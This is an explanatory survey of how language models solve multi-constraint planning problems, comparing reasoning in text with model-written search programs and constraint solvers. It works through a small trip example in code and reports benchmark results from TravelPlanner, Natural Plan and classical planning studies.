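# Planning under many constraints with language models: reasoning in text versus writing code that searches

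## The planning problem and the ways a language model can attack it

Multi-constraint planning is the task of finding a plan that satisfies several conditions at once, such as a trip that fits the traveller's dates, budget and available flights. A large language model can reason its way to a plan in words, or write a program that lists the possible plans and discards those that break a condition. It can also restate the conditions in a formal language and hand them to a constraint solver, which is tested software that searches for values that satisfy them. Studies from 2025 and 2026 compare these methods, often on the same test problems, and disagree about which works best and by how much.

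### Constraint satisfaction

Most of those test problems are constraint satisfaction problems. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) defines such a problem by a set of variables, a domain for each variable (the values it may take) and a set of constraints, which are true-or-false rules about one or more variables. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain and breaks no constraint. When scheduling a meeting, for example, the variables are the start and end hours, the domain is the working day, and the constraints are the meeting's length and the hours when somebody is busy.

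If each of n variables can take d values, there are d^n combinations, because each variable multiplies the total by d. Five variables with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and ten such variables give ten billion. Each combination is a candidate plan, meaning a complete plan that may or may not satisfy the constraints. Checking one candidate takes little computation, because each constraint is tested only once. For a trip, this means adding up the days, looking up each flight in a list and comparing a few dates.

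Writing the problem down also takes little work. Amonkar and colleagues put the work of stating the variables and values at O(n + d), meaning it grows in proportion to n + d, and the work of searching at O(d^n) in the worst case. This gap is the main theoretical reason to have a language model describe the problem and a program do the search.

"Planning" has a narrower meaning elsewhere in AI research. In classical planning, a planner is given a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and must find a sequence of actions from the start to the goal. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, point out that the popular travel and meeting benchmarks are scheduling problems, which are equivalent to constraint satisfaction and easier in the worst case than classical planning. A method that does well on these benchmarks may still do badly at classical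 planning.

### One trip, worked three ways

Amonkar and colleagues reproduce a small task from Natural Plan, a benchmark by Google DeepMind. A traveller has 7 days and wants to spend 4 in Madrid, 3 in Dublin and 2 in Tallinn. Direct flights connect Madrid with Dublin and Dublin with Tallinn. The traveller must attend a workshop in Tallinn on days 6 and 7.

The stays add up to nine days, two more than the trip has. They fit because a travel day counts for both cities, and a trip to three cities has two travel days. The request never states this rule in words. A reader has to infer it from the arithmetic, or from the sample output format, where one stay ends on the day the next begins. With the rule in place, the order of the cities fixes all the dates, so there are only six candidate plans:

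| Order | Days in each city | Direct flights exist | In Tallinn on days 6–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, Dublin, Tallinn | 1–4, 4–6, 6–7 | yes | yes |
| Tallinn, Dublin, Madrid | 1–2, 2–4, 4–7 | yes | no |
| Dublin, Madrid, Tallinn | 1–3, 3–6, 6–7 | no | yes |
| Madrid, Tallinn, Dublin | 1–4, 4–5, 5–7 | no | no |
| Dublin, Tallinn, Madrid | 1–3, 3–4, 4–7 | no | no |
| Tallinn, Madrid, Dublin | 1–2, 2–5, 5–7 | no | no |

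Only two orders fit the flights, and only one of those also fits the workshop. But the number of candidates depends on the choice of variables. With seven variables instead, one for the city where the traveller ends each day, the same trip would have 3^7 = 2,187 combinations.

Text-only reasoning means producing the plan by generating text alone, with no program run. Its basic form is chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write long chains of this kind. For the trip above, a good chain might run:

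> The stays sum to 9 days and the trip lasts 7, so both travel days must count twice. Tallinn takes 2 days and the workshop is on days 6–7, so Tallinn comes last. Only Dublin has a flight to Tallinn, so Dublin comes before it, on days 4–6. That leaves Madrid for days 1–4, and Madrid has a flight to Dublin.

This reasoning reaches the answer without checking most of the six orders, but it depends on every sentence being right. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) includes two partial chains that GPT-OSS-20B wrote for a six-city, 18-day trip. In one, the model added up the stays, got 23 days, and raised the possibility that they overlapped. In the other, it skipped the sum and concluded that a show in Bucharest ending on day 10 clashed with a conference in Dublin starting on day 10. The first chain led to a plan that satisfied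 all the constraints, and the second led to one that satisfied none.

An enumerate-and-filter program generates every candidate plan and keeps those that pass all the coded conditions. In the programming language Python, the whole trip takes a dozen lines:

```python
from itertools import permutations

stay = {"Madrid": 4, "Dublin": 3, "Tallinn": 2}
flights = [{"Madrid", "Dublin"}, {"Dublin", "Tallinn"}]

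for order in permutations(stay):
    day, plan = 1, {}
    for city in order:
        plan[city] = (day, day + stay[city] - 1)
        day = plan[city][1]          # a travel day counts for both cities
    connected = all({a, b} in flights for a, b in zip(order, order[1:]))
    if connected and plan["Tallinn"] == (6, 7):
        print(plan)
```

The loop tries all six orders and prints one plan. *Programming over Thinking* (Goh, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system, SCOPE, that divides the work in the same way. A "combination function" lists the possible city orders with their dates, and a separate "filter function" tests each one against the flights and the fixed days.

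With a constraint solver, the model writes down the conditions and no search procedure. The solver Z3, for instance, accepts them through Python. Here M, D and T stand for the first day in Madrid, Dublin and Tallinn:

```python
from z3 import Ints, Solver, Distinct, Or

M, D, T = Ints("M D T")
s = Solver()
s.add(Distinct(M, D, T))
s.add(Or(M == 1, M == D + 2))               # start in Madrid, or fly in from Dublin
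s.add(Or(D == 1, D == M + 3, D == T + 1))   # start in Dublin, or fly in from either city
s.add(Or(T == 1, T == D + 2))               # start in Tallinn, or fly in from Dublin
s.add(T == 6)                               # workshop on days 6 and 7
print(s.check(), s.model())
```

The solver returns M = 1, D = 4 and T = 6, which is the same plan. Once T is 6, the fourth condition forces D to be 4, and the third then forces M to be 1, so the solver need not try the orders one by one. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) encodes much larger travel problems for Z3 in this style, with further variables for hotels, restaurants and costs.

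Both programs depend on a formalization, which is a translation of the request from ordinary language into variables, possible values and constraints. If the model gets the travel-day rule wrong and starts each stay the day after the previous one ends, the Python program prints nothing, because Tallinn never falls on days 6–7. This is a mistranslation, since the program has correctly solved a different problem from the one in the request.

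### Soundness and completeness

A method is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a valid plan whenever one exists. A method can have one property without the other. Without the workshop condition, the Python program would not be sound, because it would also print the invalid Tallinn-first trip. If the program instead treated the flights as one-way, from Madrid to Dublin and from Dublin to Tallinn, it would still solve this task. But it would not be complete, because it would miss the only valid plan if the workshop moved to days 1–2.

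Chain-of-thought on its own guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, however often its answers are right. By contrast, Hao and colleagues call the solver Z3 sound and complete, and conclude that their system will find a plan if there is one. The guarantee covers the constraints as the language model wrote them, which may differ from what the user asked for. It also assumes enough time, and Hao and colleagues stop the solver after 30 minutes per request. Within those limits, a solver can establish that no plan exists, which is hard to do reliably in text. If the Tallinn workshop fell on days 3–4, for example, no order of cities would work, and Z3 would report that the constraints cannot all hold. Hao and colleagues then have Z3 identify a set of conflicting constraints so that the language model can suggest a change to the user.

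A model that reasons in text can also be combined with code that checks its plans. Valmeekam and colleagues put a model in a loop with a verifier, a program that tests each proposed plan and sends back the errors. If the verifier is sound, any plan the loop accepts is valid. Completeness still depends on the model, because the verifier can accept only plans that the model proposes.

### TravelPlanner

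Most of the evidence on these methods comes from two benchmarks. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips in the United States lasting 3, 5 or 7 days and covering one, two or three cities. Of these, 45 are for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions come from a fixed database of about four million records. In the "two-stage" mode, the model has to gather this information with search tools before it plans. In the "sole-planning" mode, it receives the relevant records at the start, which tests planning separately from search.

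A plan must satisfy two groups of constraints. The eight commonsense constraints go unstated in the request:

- every item in the plan exists in the database
- no key information is missing
- each day's activities are in that day's city
- the route between cities is reasonable
- no restaurant appears twice
- no attraction appears twice
- the means of transport do not conflict, as a flight and the traveller's own car would
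- each stay meets the accommodation's minimum number of nights

The user can set five hard constraints: budget, room type, house rules (such as allowing pets), cuisine and means of transport. An easy request includes only a budget, a medium one adds one more constraint, and a hard one has three. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, so every request can be met. Xie and colleagues then reset each budget based on the cost of the human plan, because a loose budget would have allowed too many plans.

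To score a plan, a language model first converts it into a structured table, and scripts then check the table against the constraints, without comparing the plan to the human one. The micro pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the plans satisfy, while the macro pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint in a group. The final pass rate, which later papers often call the success rate, counts only plans that satisfy every constraint. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) likewise requires a plan to meet all 13 constraints, and submits its test plans to the benchmark's official servers for blind evaluation. These rates can differ widely. In the original sole-planning test, GPT-4-Turbo's plans met 80.6% of the individual commonsense constraints, but only 4.4% of the plans met every constraint.

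Some of the rules behind the scripts are hard to guess. Goh and colleagues note that the request does not state whether a group too large for one car should book two. They therefore wrote out eight such rules and gave them to every method they tested. This makes the comparison among those methods fairer, but their TravelPlanner scores are not exactly comparable with scores from studies that left the rules unstated.

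### Natural Plan

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tests planning alone by supplying all the necessary information in the request. It has 1,600 trip tasks like the Madrid example, 1,000 meeting tasks and 1,000 calendar tasks. In a meeting task, a visitor to San Francisco tries to see as many friends as possible, given where and when each is free and the driving times between them. A calendar task is to find a half-hour or one-hour slot when everyone is free, either for two to seven people on one day or for two people across one to five days. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash already saturate the benchmark.

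The trip tasks have between 3 and 10 cities, though later papers disagree about the range. Zheng and colleagues sample between 3 and 10 cities per trip and report results for ten. Goh and colleagues give the range as 3 to 8 cities "across 8 levels", but 3 to 8 makes only six levels, and their own worked example visits ten cities. Valmeekam and colleagues ran 200 ten-city trips, which matches an even split of 1,600 tasks over eight city counts. The difference matters for a program that lists every order, since eight cities have 40,320 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million.

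Zheng and colleagues score answers by exact match. For a trip, a script extracts the day, departure city and arrival city of every flight, and the answer counts only if all of them agree with a single reference, the "golden plan". They justify this by saying that they added enough constraints to leave one solution per task. If a task did have a second valid plan, that plan would score zero. For example, without the workshop in the Madrid trip, both the Madrid-first and the Tallinn-first orders would be valid, but exact match would accept only the one in the golden plan.

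Amonkar and colleagues instead wrote out the constraints for a sample of 100 tasks per domain and accepted any plan that satisfied them all. If the reference plan is valid, this method passes every trip plan that exact match passes, and possibly more. Goh and colleagues report exact-match scores, so part of any gap between the two groups' trip results may come from the difference in scoring.

Zhang and colleagues use a third measure, the average share of constraints satisfied, which gives partial credit. With the workshop back in place, the Tallinn-first trip has seven conditions if we count the three stays, the total length, the two flights and the workshop. The plan meets all of them except the workshop, so it scores 86%, while both stricter methods would give it zero.

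Checking constraints is not enough for meeting tasks, because the plan should also include as many friends as possible. A plan to see one friend can respect every opening time and driving time even when a better plan would have reached four. Amonkar and colleagues list constraints on times, places, travel and minimum durations for this task, but none on the number of friends met. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) treats that number as a separate objective and deducts points when a plan falls short of it.

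## The case for letting the model reason in text

Real requests seldom define a valid plan in advance, as benchmarks such as TravelPlanner do. Someone might ask for a relaxed week in Ireland with a parent who has a bad knee, for about €2,000. The request has no list of variables, no rule about stairs, and no threshold for "relaxed" or "about". Whoever writes a program for it has to settle these points first. A language model that reasons in text can start planning straight away, rule out a fourth-floor flat without a lift, and accept a slightly more expensive hotel because it shortens the walk to dinner.

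Reasoning in text also lets the model revise its interpretation of the request while it plans. In the Madrid trip, it can infer the travel-day rule after finding that the stays do not fit. If a program leaves the rule out and finds no plan, someone has to work out whether the trip is impossible or the program is wrong.

*HyperTree Planning* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accepts that a language model combined with external planning tools can be highly accurate, but argues that such tools take a lot of engineering and do not carry over well between datasets. A prompt that asks for reasoning in text needs little of that work, and it tends to produce better plans when used with a better model. Of all the advantages claimed for text, this improvement with better models has the most evidence. The evidence on vague preferences is much thinner, because the travel benchmarks use scripts for scoring,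 and a script cannot check whether a week was relaxed.

### Chain-of-thought

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes chain-of-thought as a sequence of samples. Given a request x, the model writes intermediate thoughts z₁ to zₙ and then an answer y. It draws each thought from p(zᵢ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁), the probability of the next thought given the request and the earlier thoughts, and the answer from p(y | x, z₁, …, zₙ). Each step therefore depends on all the earlier ones, including any that are wrong. Reasoning models often correct themselves in their long chains, but the procedure doesn't require them to.

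A common extension, self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning independently and returns the most frequent answer. Yao and colleagues note that this works only when there are few possible answers, as in a multiple-choice question. If a model samples ten chains to plan a week in Ireland, it may well produce ten different plans, and then no plan is the most frequent.

### Tree search over text

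Yao and colleagues replaced the single chain with a tree, in which each node is a partial solution. The method repeats four steps:

1. Propose: the model writes several possible next steps for a partial solution.
2. Score: the model judges each result, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. Prune: the search drops the results with low scores.
4. Expand: the search returns to step 1 with the results that remain.

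An ordinary search algorithm runs this cycle. Breadth-first search keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each level of the tree. Depth-first search follows the most promising one until it is complete or its score falls too low, then backs up to try another.

For the Madrid trip, the model would propose three starting cities. Tallinn should score "impossible", because the workshop comes at the end of the trip. Dublin may look possible until the next step, when both continuations fail: Madrid has no flight to Tallinn, and going straight to Tallinn gets the traveller there too early. So the only valid plan starts in Madrid. But the language model does the scoring, and if it wrongly marks Madrid "impossible", the search discards that plan. Tree search over text is therefore neither sound nor complete, although it borrows its structure from classical search.

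Yao and colleagues tested tree search with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be solved with 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. On 100 fairly hard games, chain-of-thought solved 4%. Tree search solved 45% when it kept one partial solution per level and 74% when it kept five. About 60% of the chains failed at the first equation, where tree search can still try another option. Extra attempts alone do not explain the gain, since 100 separate chains per game produced a correct answer for only 49% of the games. However, tree search needs many more model calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates about 70 nodes per game with four calls per node, or roughly 280 calls for one small puzzle.

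When success is hard to score, the model can compare partial solutions and vote for the best one. Yao and colleagues used voting to write coherent passages, and the same method could choose the more relaxed of two itineraries. Voting comes close to weighing a vague preference, although it reflects the model's idea of a relaxed trip, which may differ from the traveller's.

### EvoAgent

Multi-agent methods divide the work among several copies of a language model, each with its own role and instructions. People usually write the roles by hand, but *EVOAGENT* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024) generates them with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly creates variants and selects among them. Its example is a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach with a budget of $1,400 and pet-friendly accommodation.

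1. Initialization: a single agent drafts a plan, which names no flight and no pet-friendly room.
2. Crossover and mutation: in crossover, the model reviews the draft and updates the agent's skills where the draft falls short. In mutation, it changes the new agents so that they differ from their parents. The example produces an accommodation agent, a transportation agent and a hotel agent.
3. Selection: the model checks that each new agent keeps its parent's characteristics and is different enough to be useful. It drops the hotel agent as a duplicate of the accommodation agent.
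4. Update: each remaining agent writes its own plan, one with a pet-friendly apartment and one with a flight, and the model merges these with the earlier draft.

The process can then repeat from step 2. The selection step compares the agents rather than their plans, and no program adds up the costs of the merged trip to check that the total is still under $1,400.

On TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, EvoAgent raised GPT-4's success rate from 2.2% to 7.2% (from 4 valid plans to 13). Yuan and colleagues also compared it with a version in which the original agent wrote three plans and then combined them. Averaged over GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, EvoAgent met 68.9% of the commonsense constraints and this version met 61.4%, so the specialized roles helped more than extra attempts alone. But EvoAgent met only slightly more of the user's own constraints, such as budget and room type, than a direct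 answer did (14.0% against 13.7%). A later method, *EvoMAS* (2026), also evolves which model each agent uses and how the agents communicate, and was tested on coding, reasoning and tool use.

### HyperTree Planning

HyperTree Planning has the model write an outline before it plans. In an ordinary tree of thoughts, the branches below a node are alternatives, and the search eventually picks one. In a hypertree, one branch can lead to a whole set of subtasks that all need doing. "Plan the trip" might split into transport, accommodation, restaurants and attractions, and accommodation might split again into room type, house rules and cost. Gui and colleagues build the outline in four stages:

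1. Selection: the model picks the most promising outlines so far and, in each one, a subtask that it can still divide.
2. Expansion: it applies one or more rules for dividing that subtask, and each rule adds an alternative branch.
3. Construction: it repeats the first two stages until nothing is left to divide or it reaches a limit.
4. Decision: it chooses the best complete outline.

The model then fills in the outline using the available flights, hotels and other records, and writes the final plan. The rules for dividing tasks come from each dataset's description, so even this method needs some specification, though a looser one than a solver needs.

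With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the method reached 36.1% on the TravelPlanner validation set, compared with 5.6% for chain-of-thought and 8.9% for EvoAgent. Dividing the task accounted for most of the gain, since the score fell to 7.2% when Gui and colleagues removed that part. They acknowledge that the method cannot backtrack. If the hotel uses up the budget, the method cannot go back and choose a different flight.

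### Gains from newer models

Gui and colleagues' own results suggested that elaborate prompting might matter less than using a reasoning model. On Blocksworld, a classical planning task about stacking blocks, HyperTree Planning with Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 67.2% of the problems, while the early reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% without any such method.

Goh and colleagues later ran the text methods on TravelPlanner with three successive OpenAI models. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each method produced a fully valid plan. It has no EvoAgent result for GPT-5.

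| Method | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 31.5 | 80.4 | 91.5 |
| Tree search over text | 26.1 | 75.8 | 85.3 |
| EvoAgent | 0.0 | 21.3 | – |
| HyperTree Planning | 16.1 | 0.8 | 11.5 |

Plain chain-of-thought scored highest with every model, and its score rose by 60 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Google's models improved similarly, from 25.3% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 93.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low scores for the multi-agent and outline methods are harder to interpret. HyperTree Planning did worse with o3 than with the weaker GPT-4o, which suggests that its prompts were poorly suited to o3. These results don't cover how text compares with code on the same requests, or how well text works as the number of combinations grows.

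Chain-of-thought with GPT-4o scored 4.4% in Gui and colleagues' test and 31.5% in Goh and colleagues' test. Goh and colleagues' prompts included worked examples and eight written-out rules, which probably explain much of the difference. If so, GPT-4o had not inferred those rules from common sense. But some of them are hardly common sense, such as the rule that travel between cities happens only on odd-numbered days.

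### Frontier models against classical planners

The best evidence that models can search in text comes from classical planning, which is harder in the worst case than the travel tasks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Using new tasks reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers in training. The tasks were also much larger than those usually used to test language models, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, compared with at most five in the popular PlanBench dataset.

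Each task was written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard formal language for such problems. One file defines the possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. A second file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. The prompt also contained worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had no tools and one attempt per task. A program called VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners, including two winners of the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

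Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison. GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations with random strings. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it removes the clues a language model can take from words such as "truck" and "drive". The table shows the number of tasks solved, out of 45 in each domain, before and after the renaming.

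| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 21 | 31 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 38 | 40 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 10 | 18 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (coordinating planetary rovers) | 31 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 10 |
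| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 27 | 34 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 205 | 231 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead comes from a few domains. It was far ahead in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, but it solved only about half as many Rovers tasks as the planner and clearly trailed in Sokoban and Miconic. The overall lead of 11 tasks is small given that each task was attempted only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks after the renaming, which presumably did not make them easier, so chance alone may change a domain's score by several tasks. The three planners had different strengths, and running all three on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks, the sum of the best scores in each domain.

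After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. Gemini's reasoning traces show that it often recognized a well-known domain from its structure alone, so it may have been recalling familiar problems. It recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but none of the other four domains. But it lost seven tasks in each group of four. If recall explained the result, it should have lost more in the domains it did not recognize.

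Weaker models depend much more on the names of actions and relations. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) changed these names in 40 Blocksworld tasks. The older model Qwen 2.5-72B's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, although the tasks had at most eight blocks.

Several of the valid plans in Corrêa and colleagues' study had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. However, a longer plan is not always harder to find. An elevator plan repeats the same few actions for each passenger. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) points out that a long plan may repeat a simple pattern, while a short one in Blocksworld may involve goals that interfere with each other.

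These abilities are recent. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave 93 PDDL problems to nine models of the previous generation. The two best, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63.4%, and all nine struggled with problems about a robot bartender and a household cleaning robot. On some problems, o1 wrongly concluded that no solution existed. Models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro have been tested on a related task, planning from images. In *Plan-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.5 on multi-step planning and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.9. But a model can fail there by misreading a picture, so these scores cannot be used to update the comparison with classical planners.

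Text-only planning also takes far more computing power. The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, another model in Corrêa and colleagues' study, solved 157 tasks but needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. On the renamed tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its allowed reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

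A model's plan also comes with no guarantee. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and the validator VAL caught the invalid plans. Someone without a validator would have to check each plan by other means. Any valid plan counted as a success, however long it was. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks, which works but can take many unnecessary moves. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan. For a traveller, the equivalent would be finding the cheapest trip.

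The study undermines the older claim that language models cannot search through a large planning problem in text. But it does not test the main argument for using text, because every task was already formalized. No model had to decide what "relaxed" meant or notice an unstated rule. Once someone has written the PDDL files, a classical planner can use them too, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

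## The case for having the model write the search program

Searching for a plan is mostly repetition. The Python program for the Madrid trip repeats the same checks for each of six city orders. For a ten-city trip, it would repeat them millions of times, but the code would not need to be longer. Supporters of model-written search programs therefore have the language model read the request and write the code, which it does well, and leave the search to the computer, which runs it quickly and without skipping any candidates or conditions.

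Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025) argue in *PEA* that a model can write a program that generates the reasoning for a problem more easily than it can write the reasoning itself. A search may have to try an exponentially growing number of candidates, so the full reasoning for a large problem can be extremely long, while the program that produces it stays short. They call such a program a "reasoning generator".

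To test this premise, the researchers told three OpenAI models to list every possible order of a few random three-character strings. The table shows the average percentage of these orders that each model listed.

| Strings | Possible orders | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 120 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 720 | 84.9 | 34.1 | 13.6 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

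With seven strings, the models stopped listing the orders and explained how to generate them instead. The low scores therefore show that these models avoid very long lists, not that they would make mistakes in them. A model also rarely needs the whole list, as the chain of thought for the Madrid trip showed. The argument from length is strongest when a problem has few such shortcuts or the task is to show that no plan exists.

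One program can serve every request of the same kind, so the model only has to write it once. A person can also read and test the program before relying on it, whereas a model reasoning in text writes a new chain of thought for each request.

### From program-aided reasoning to Thought of Search

In 2022 and 2023, researchers began having language models write short programs for arithmetic problems, in methods such as program-aided language models (PAL). Wang and colleagues give an example in which Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The model writes a few lines of Python that multiply 5 by 3 and subtract the result from 23, and the computer returns 8. The model still specifies every step, and the computer only does the arithmetic. For a planning problem, the program must also find out whether any combination of values satisfies all the conditions.

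*Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to search. The model writes two functions. The successor function takes a state, such as a partial plan, and returns every state reachable in one more step. The goal test checks whether a state is a solution. A standard algorithm, such as breadth-first or depth-first search, then uses these functions to look for a solution from a given starting state.

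In the Game of 24, a state is the list of numbers the player has left. The successor function picks two numbers and replaces them with the result of one operation. One path from the earlier example is [4, 9, 10, 13], then [4, 4, 10], then [4, 6], then [24]. Two numbers can give at most six results, because order matters for subtraction and division. There are six pairs to choose from at the first step, three at the second and one at the third. A puzzle therefore has at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of operations, which a computer can try in a moment.

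The same method works for the Madrid trip if each state is a list of the cities visited so far, with their dates. The successor function adds an unvisited city that has a direct flight from the last one. From an empty list, the search reaches three one-city plans, then four two-city plans, then two complete plans. The goal test rejects the plan that starts in Tallinn because it misses the workshop. The search never completes the other four orders because each needs a flight that does not exist.

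Katz and colleagues criticize methods that call the model at every step, such as tree search over text, for being inefficient and giving up soundness and completeness. On four search problems, their programs solved every task in the datasets after a few model calls. The methods they compared them with needed hundreds of thousands of calls and were much less accurate.

At roughly 280 calls per puzzle, tree search over text would need about 380,000 calls for the 1,362 puzzles in the Game of 24 dataset. Thought of Search needed an average of 2.2 calls to GPT-4 to produce functions that worked for the whole dataset. It can also search more thoroughly, keeping every partial solution instead of only the best five.

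However, the model needed a human expert to read its code and describe the mistakes, and it revised the functions until they were right. The expert had to understand both the problem and Python.

### When the two functions are sound and complete

In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues define what "right" means here. Let A be the set of actions and f(s, a) the state that results from taking action a in state s. The successor function succ(s) returns pairs of an action and the state it leads to.

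- The goal test is sound if it returns false for every state that is not a goal, and complete if it returns true for every state that is.
- The successor function is sound if succ(s) ⊆ {(a, f(s, a)) : a ∈ A}, so that it returns only legal steps.
- The successor function is complete if succ(s) ⊇ {(a, f(s, a)) : a ∈ A}, so that it returns every legal step.

The Game of 24 has simple examples of each kind of error:

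| Function | Unsound if it... | Incomplete if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Goal test | accepts [24, 1], which still has a number left over | rejects [24] |
| Successor function | turns [1, 1, 4, 6] into [5, 6], losing one of the 1s | leaves out [−2] as a successor of [6, 4] |

If both functions are sound, every solution the search returns is valid. If they are also complete and the search runs to the end without finding a solution, none exists. Breadth-first search also finds a solution with the fewest steps, because it checks every state two steps away before any state three steps away.

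These guarantees depend on comparing the functions with the true rules of the problem. When the problem is described in ordinary language, the true rules may exist only in someone's head, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. People can then test the functions on examples but cannot prove them correct.

The search also needs enough time and memory. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman, 2025), breadth-first search solved only 34 of 360 planning tasks with numeric quantities, such as fuel or money, within ten minutes and 8 GB of memory.

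GPT-4.1 then wrote a heuristic for each problem, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A search that prioritized the most promising states solved 207 tasks with the first heuristic that compiled. It solved 141 with a simple general-purpose heuristic. A bad heuristic can slow this search down, but it cannot make an invalid plan pass the goal test.

Tuisov and colleagues wrote the successor functions and goal tests by hand because they judged current models too unreliable to write them. Katz and colleagues had a model write these functions, though for small puzzles and with an expert correcting the code.

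### AutoToS: unit tests in place of an expert

Cao and colleagues' system, AutoToS, replaces the expert's comments with unit tests. A unit test runs a function on an input for which the correct output is already known. If the function fails, the system sends the model the input and the error, with an instruction to explain the mistake before correcting it. The process has four steps:

1. **First draft.** The model writes the successor function and the goal test.
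2. **Goal test.** The system tries the goal test on a few known states. In the Game of 24, it should return true for [24] and false for [3], [24, 1] and [1, 1, 4, 6].
3. **Soundness of the successor function.** The system runs a search on a few example problems with extra checks. Each function has one second to finish, and the successor function must not alter the state it receives. An optional "partial soundness test" applies a simple rule that every legal step obeys. In the Game of 24, each step must leave exactly one number fewer.
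4. **Completeness of the successor function.** This step is optional. The system checks that the function returns some known successors. For [6, 6, 6, 6], these include [0, 6, 6], [1, 6, 6], [6, 6, 12] and [6, 6, 36].

After a failure in step 3 or 4, the model revises the faulty function, and the system repeats the earlier checks as needed.

The length rule in step 3 can catch errors that are easy to miss when reading the code. In some trials, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote a successor function that combined two numbers and kept only the numbers that differed from both. Given [1, 1, 4, 6], this function adds 1 and 4 to get 5, drops the second 1 and returns [5, 6]. It works correctly on any puzzle without repeated numbers, but the rule catches the error as soon as a repeated number comes up.

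With AutoToS, a person still has to decide how to represent a state and supply the tests, though a language model can help write the tests. That person has to understand the problem but needs little or no programming skill.

Cao and colleagues tested AutoToS on the Game of 24, Blocksworld, small crosswords, a logical deduction task called PrOntoQA, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They used five models from 2024 and repeated each experiment five times, with at most ten model calls per function. They also tried three other models but excluded them because they performed poorly.

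With all the tests in use, the final code solved every task in the Game of 24, the crosswords and PrOntoQA, whichever of the five models wrote it. Results for the other two domains varied. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in the best trial and on average.

| Model | Blocksworld, best | Blocksworld, average | Sokoban, best | Sokoban, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
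| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 83 | 100 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 | 86 | 100 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 79 | 82 | 82 |

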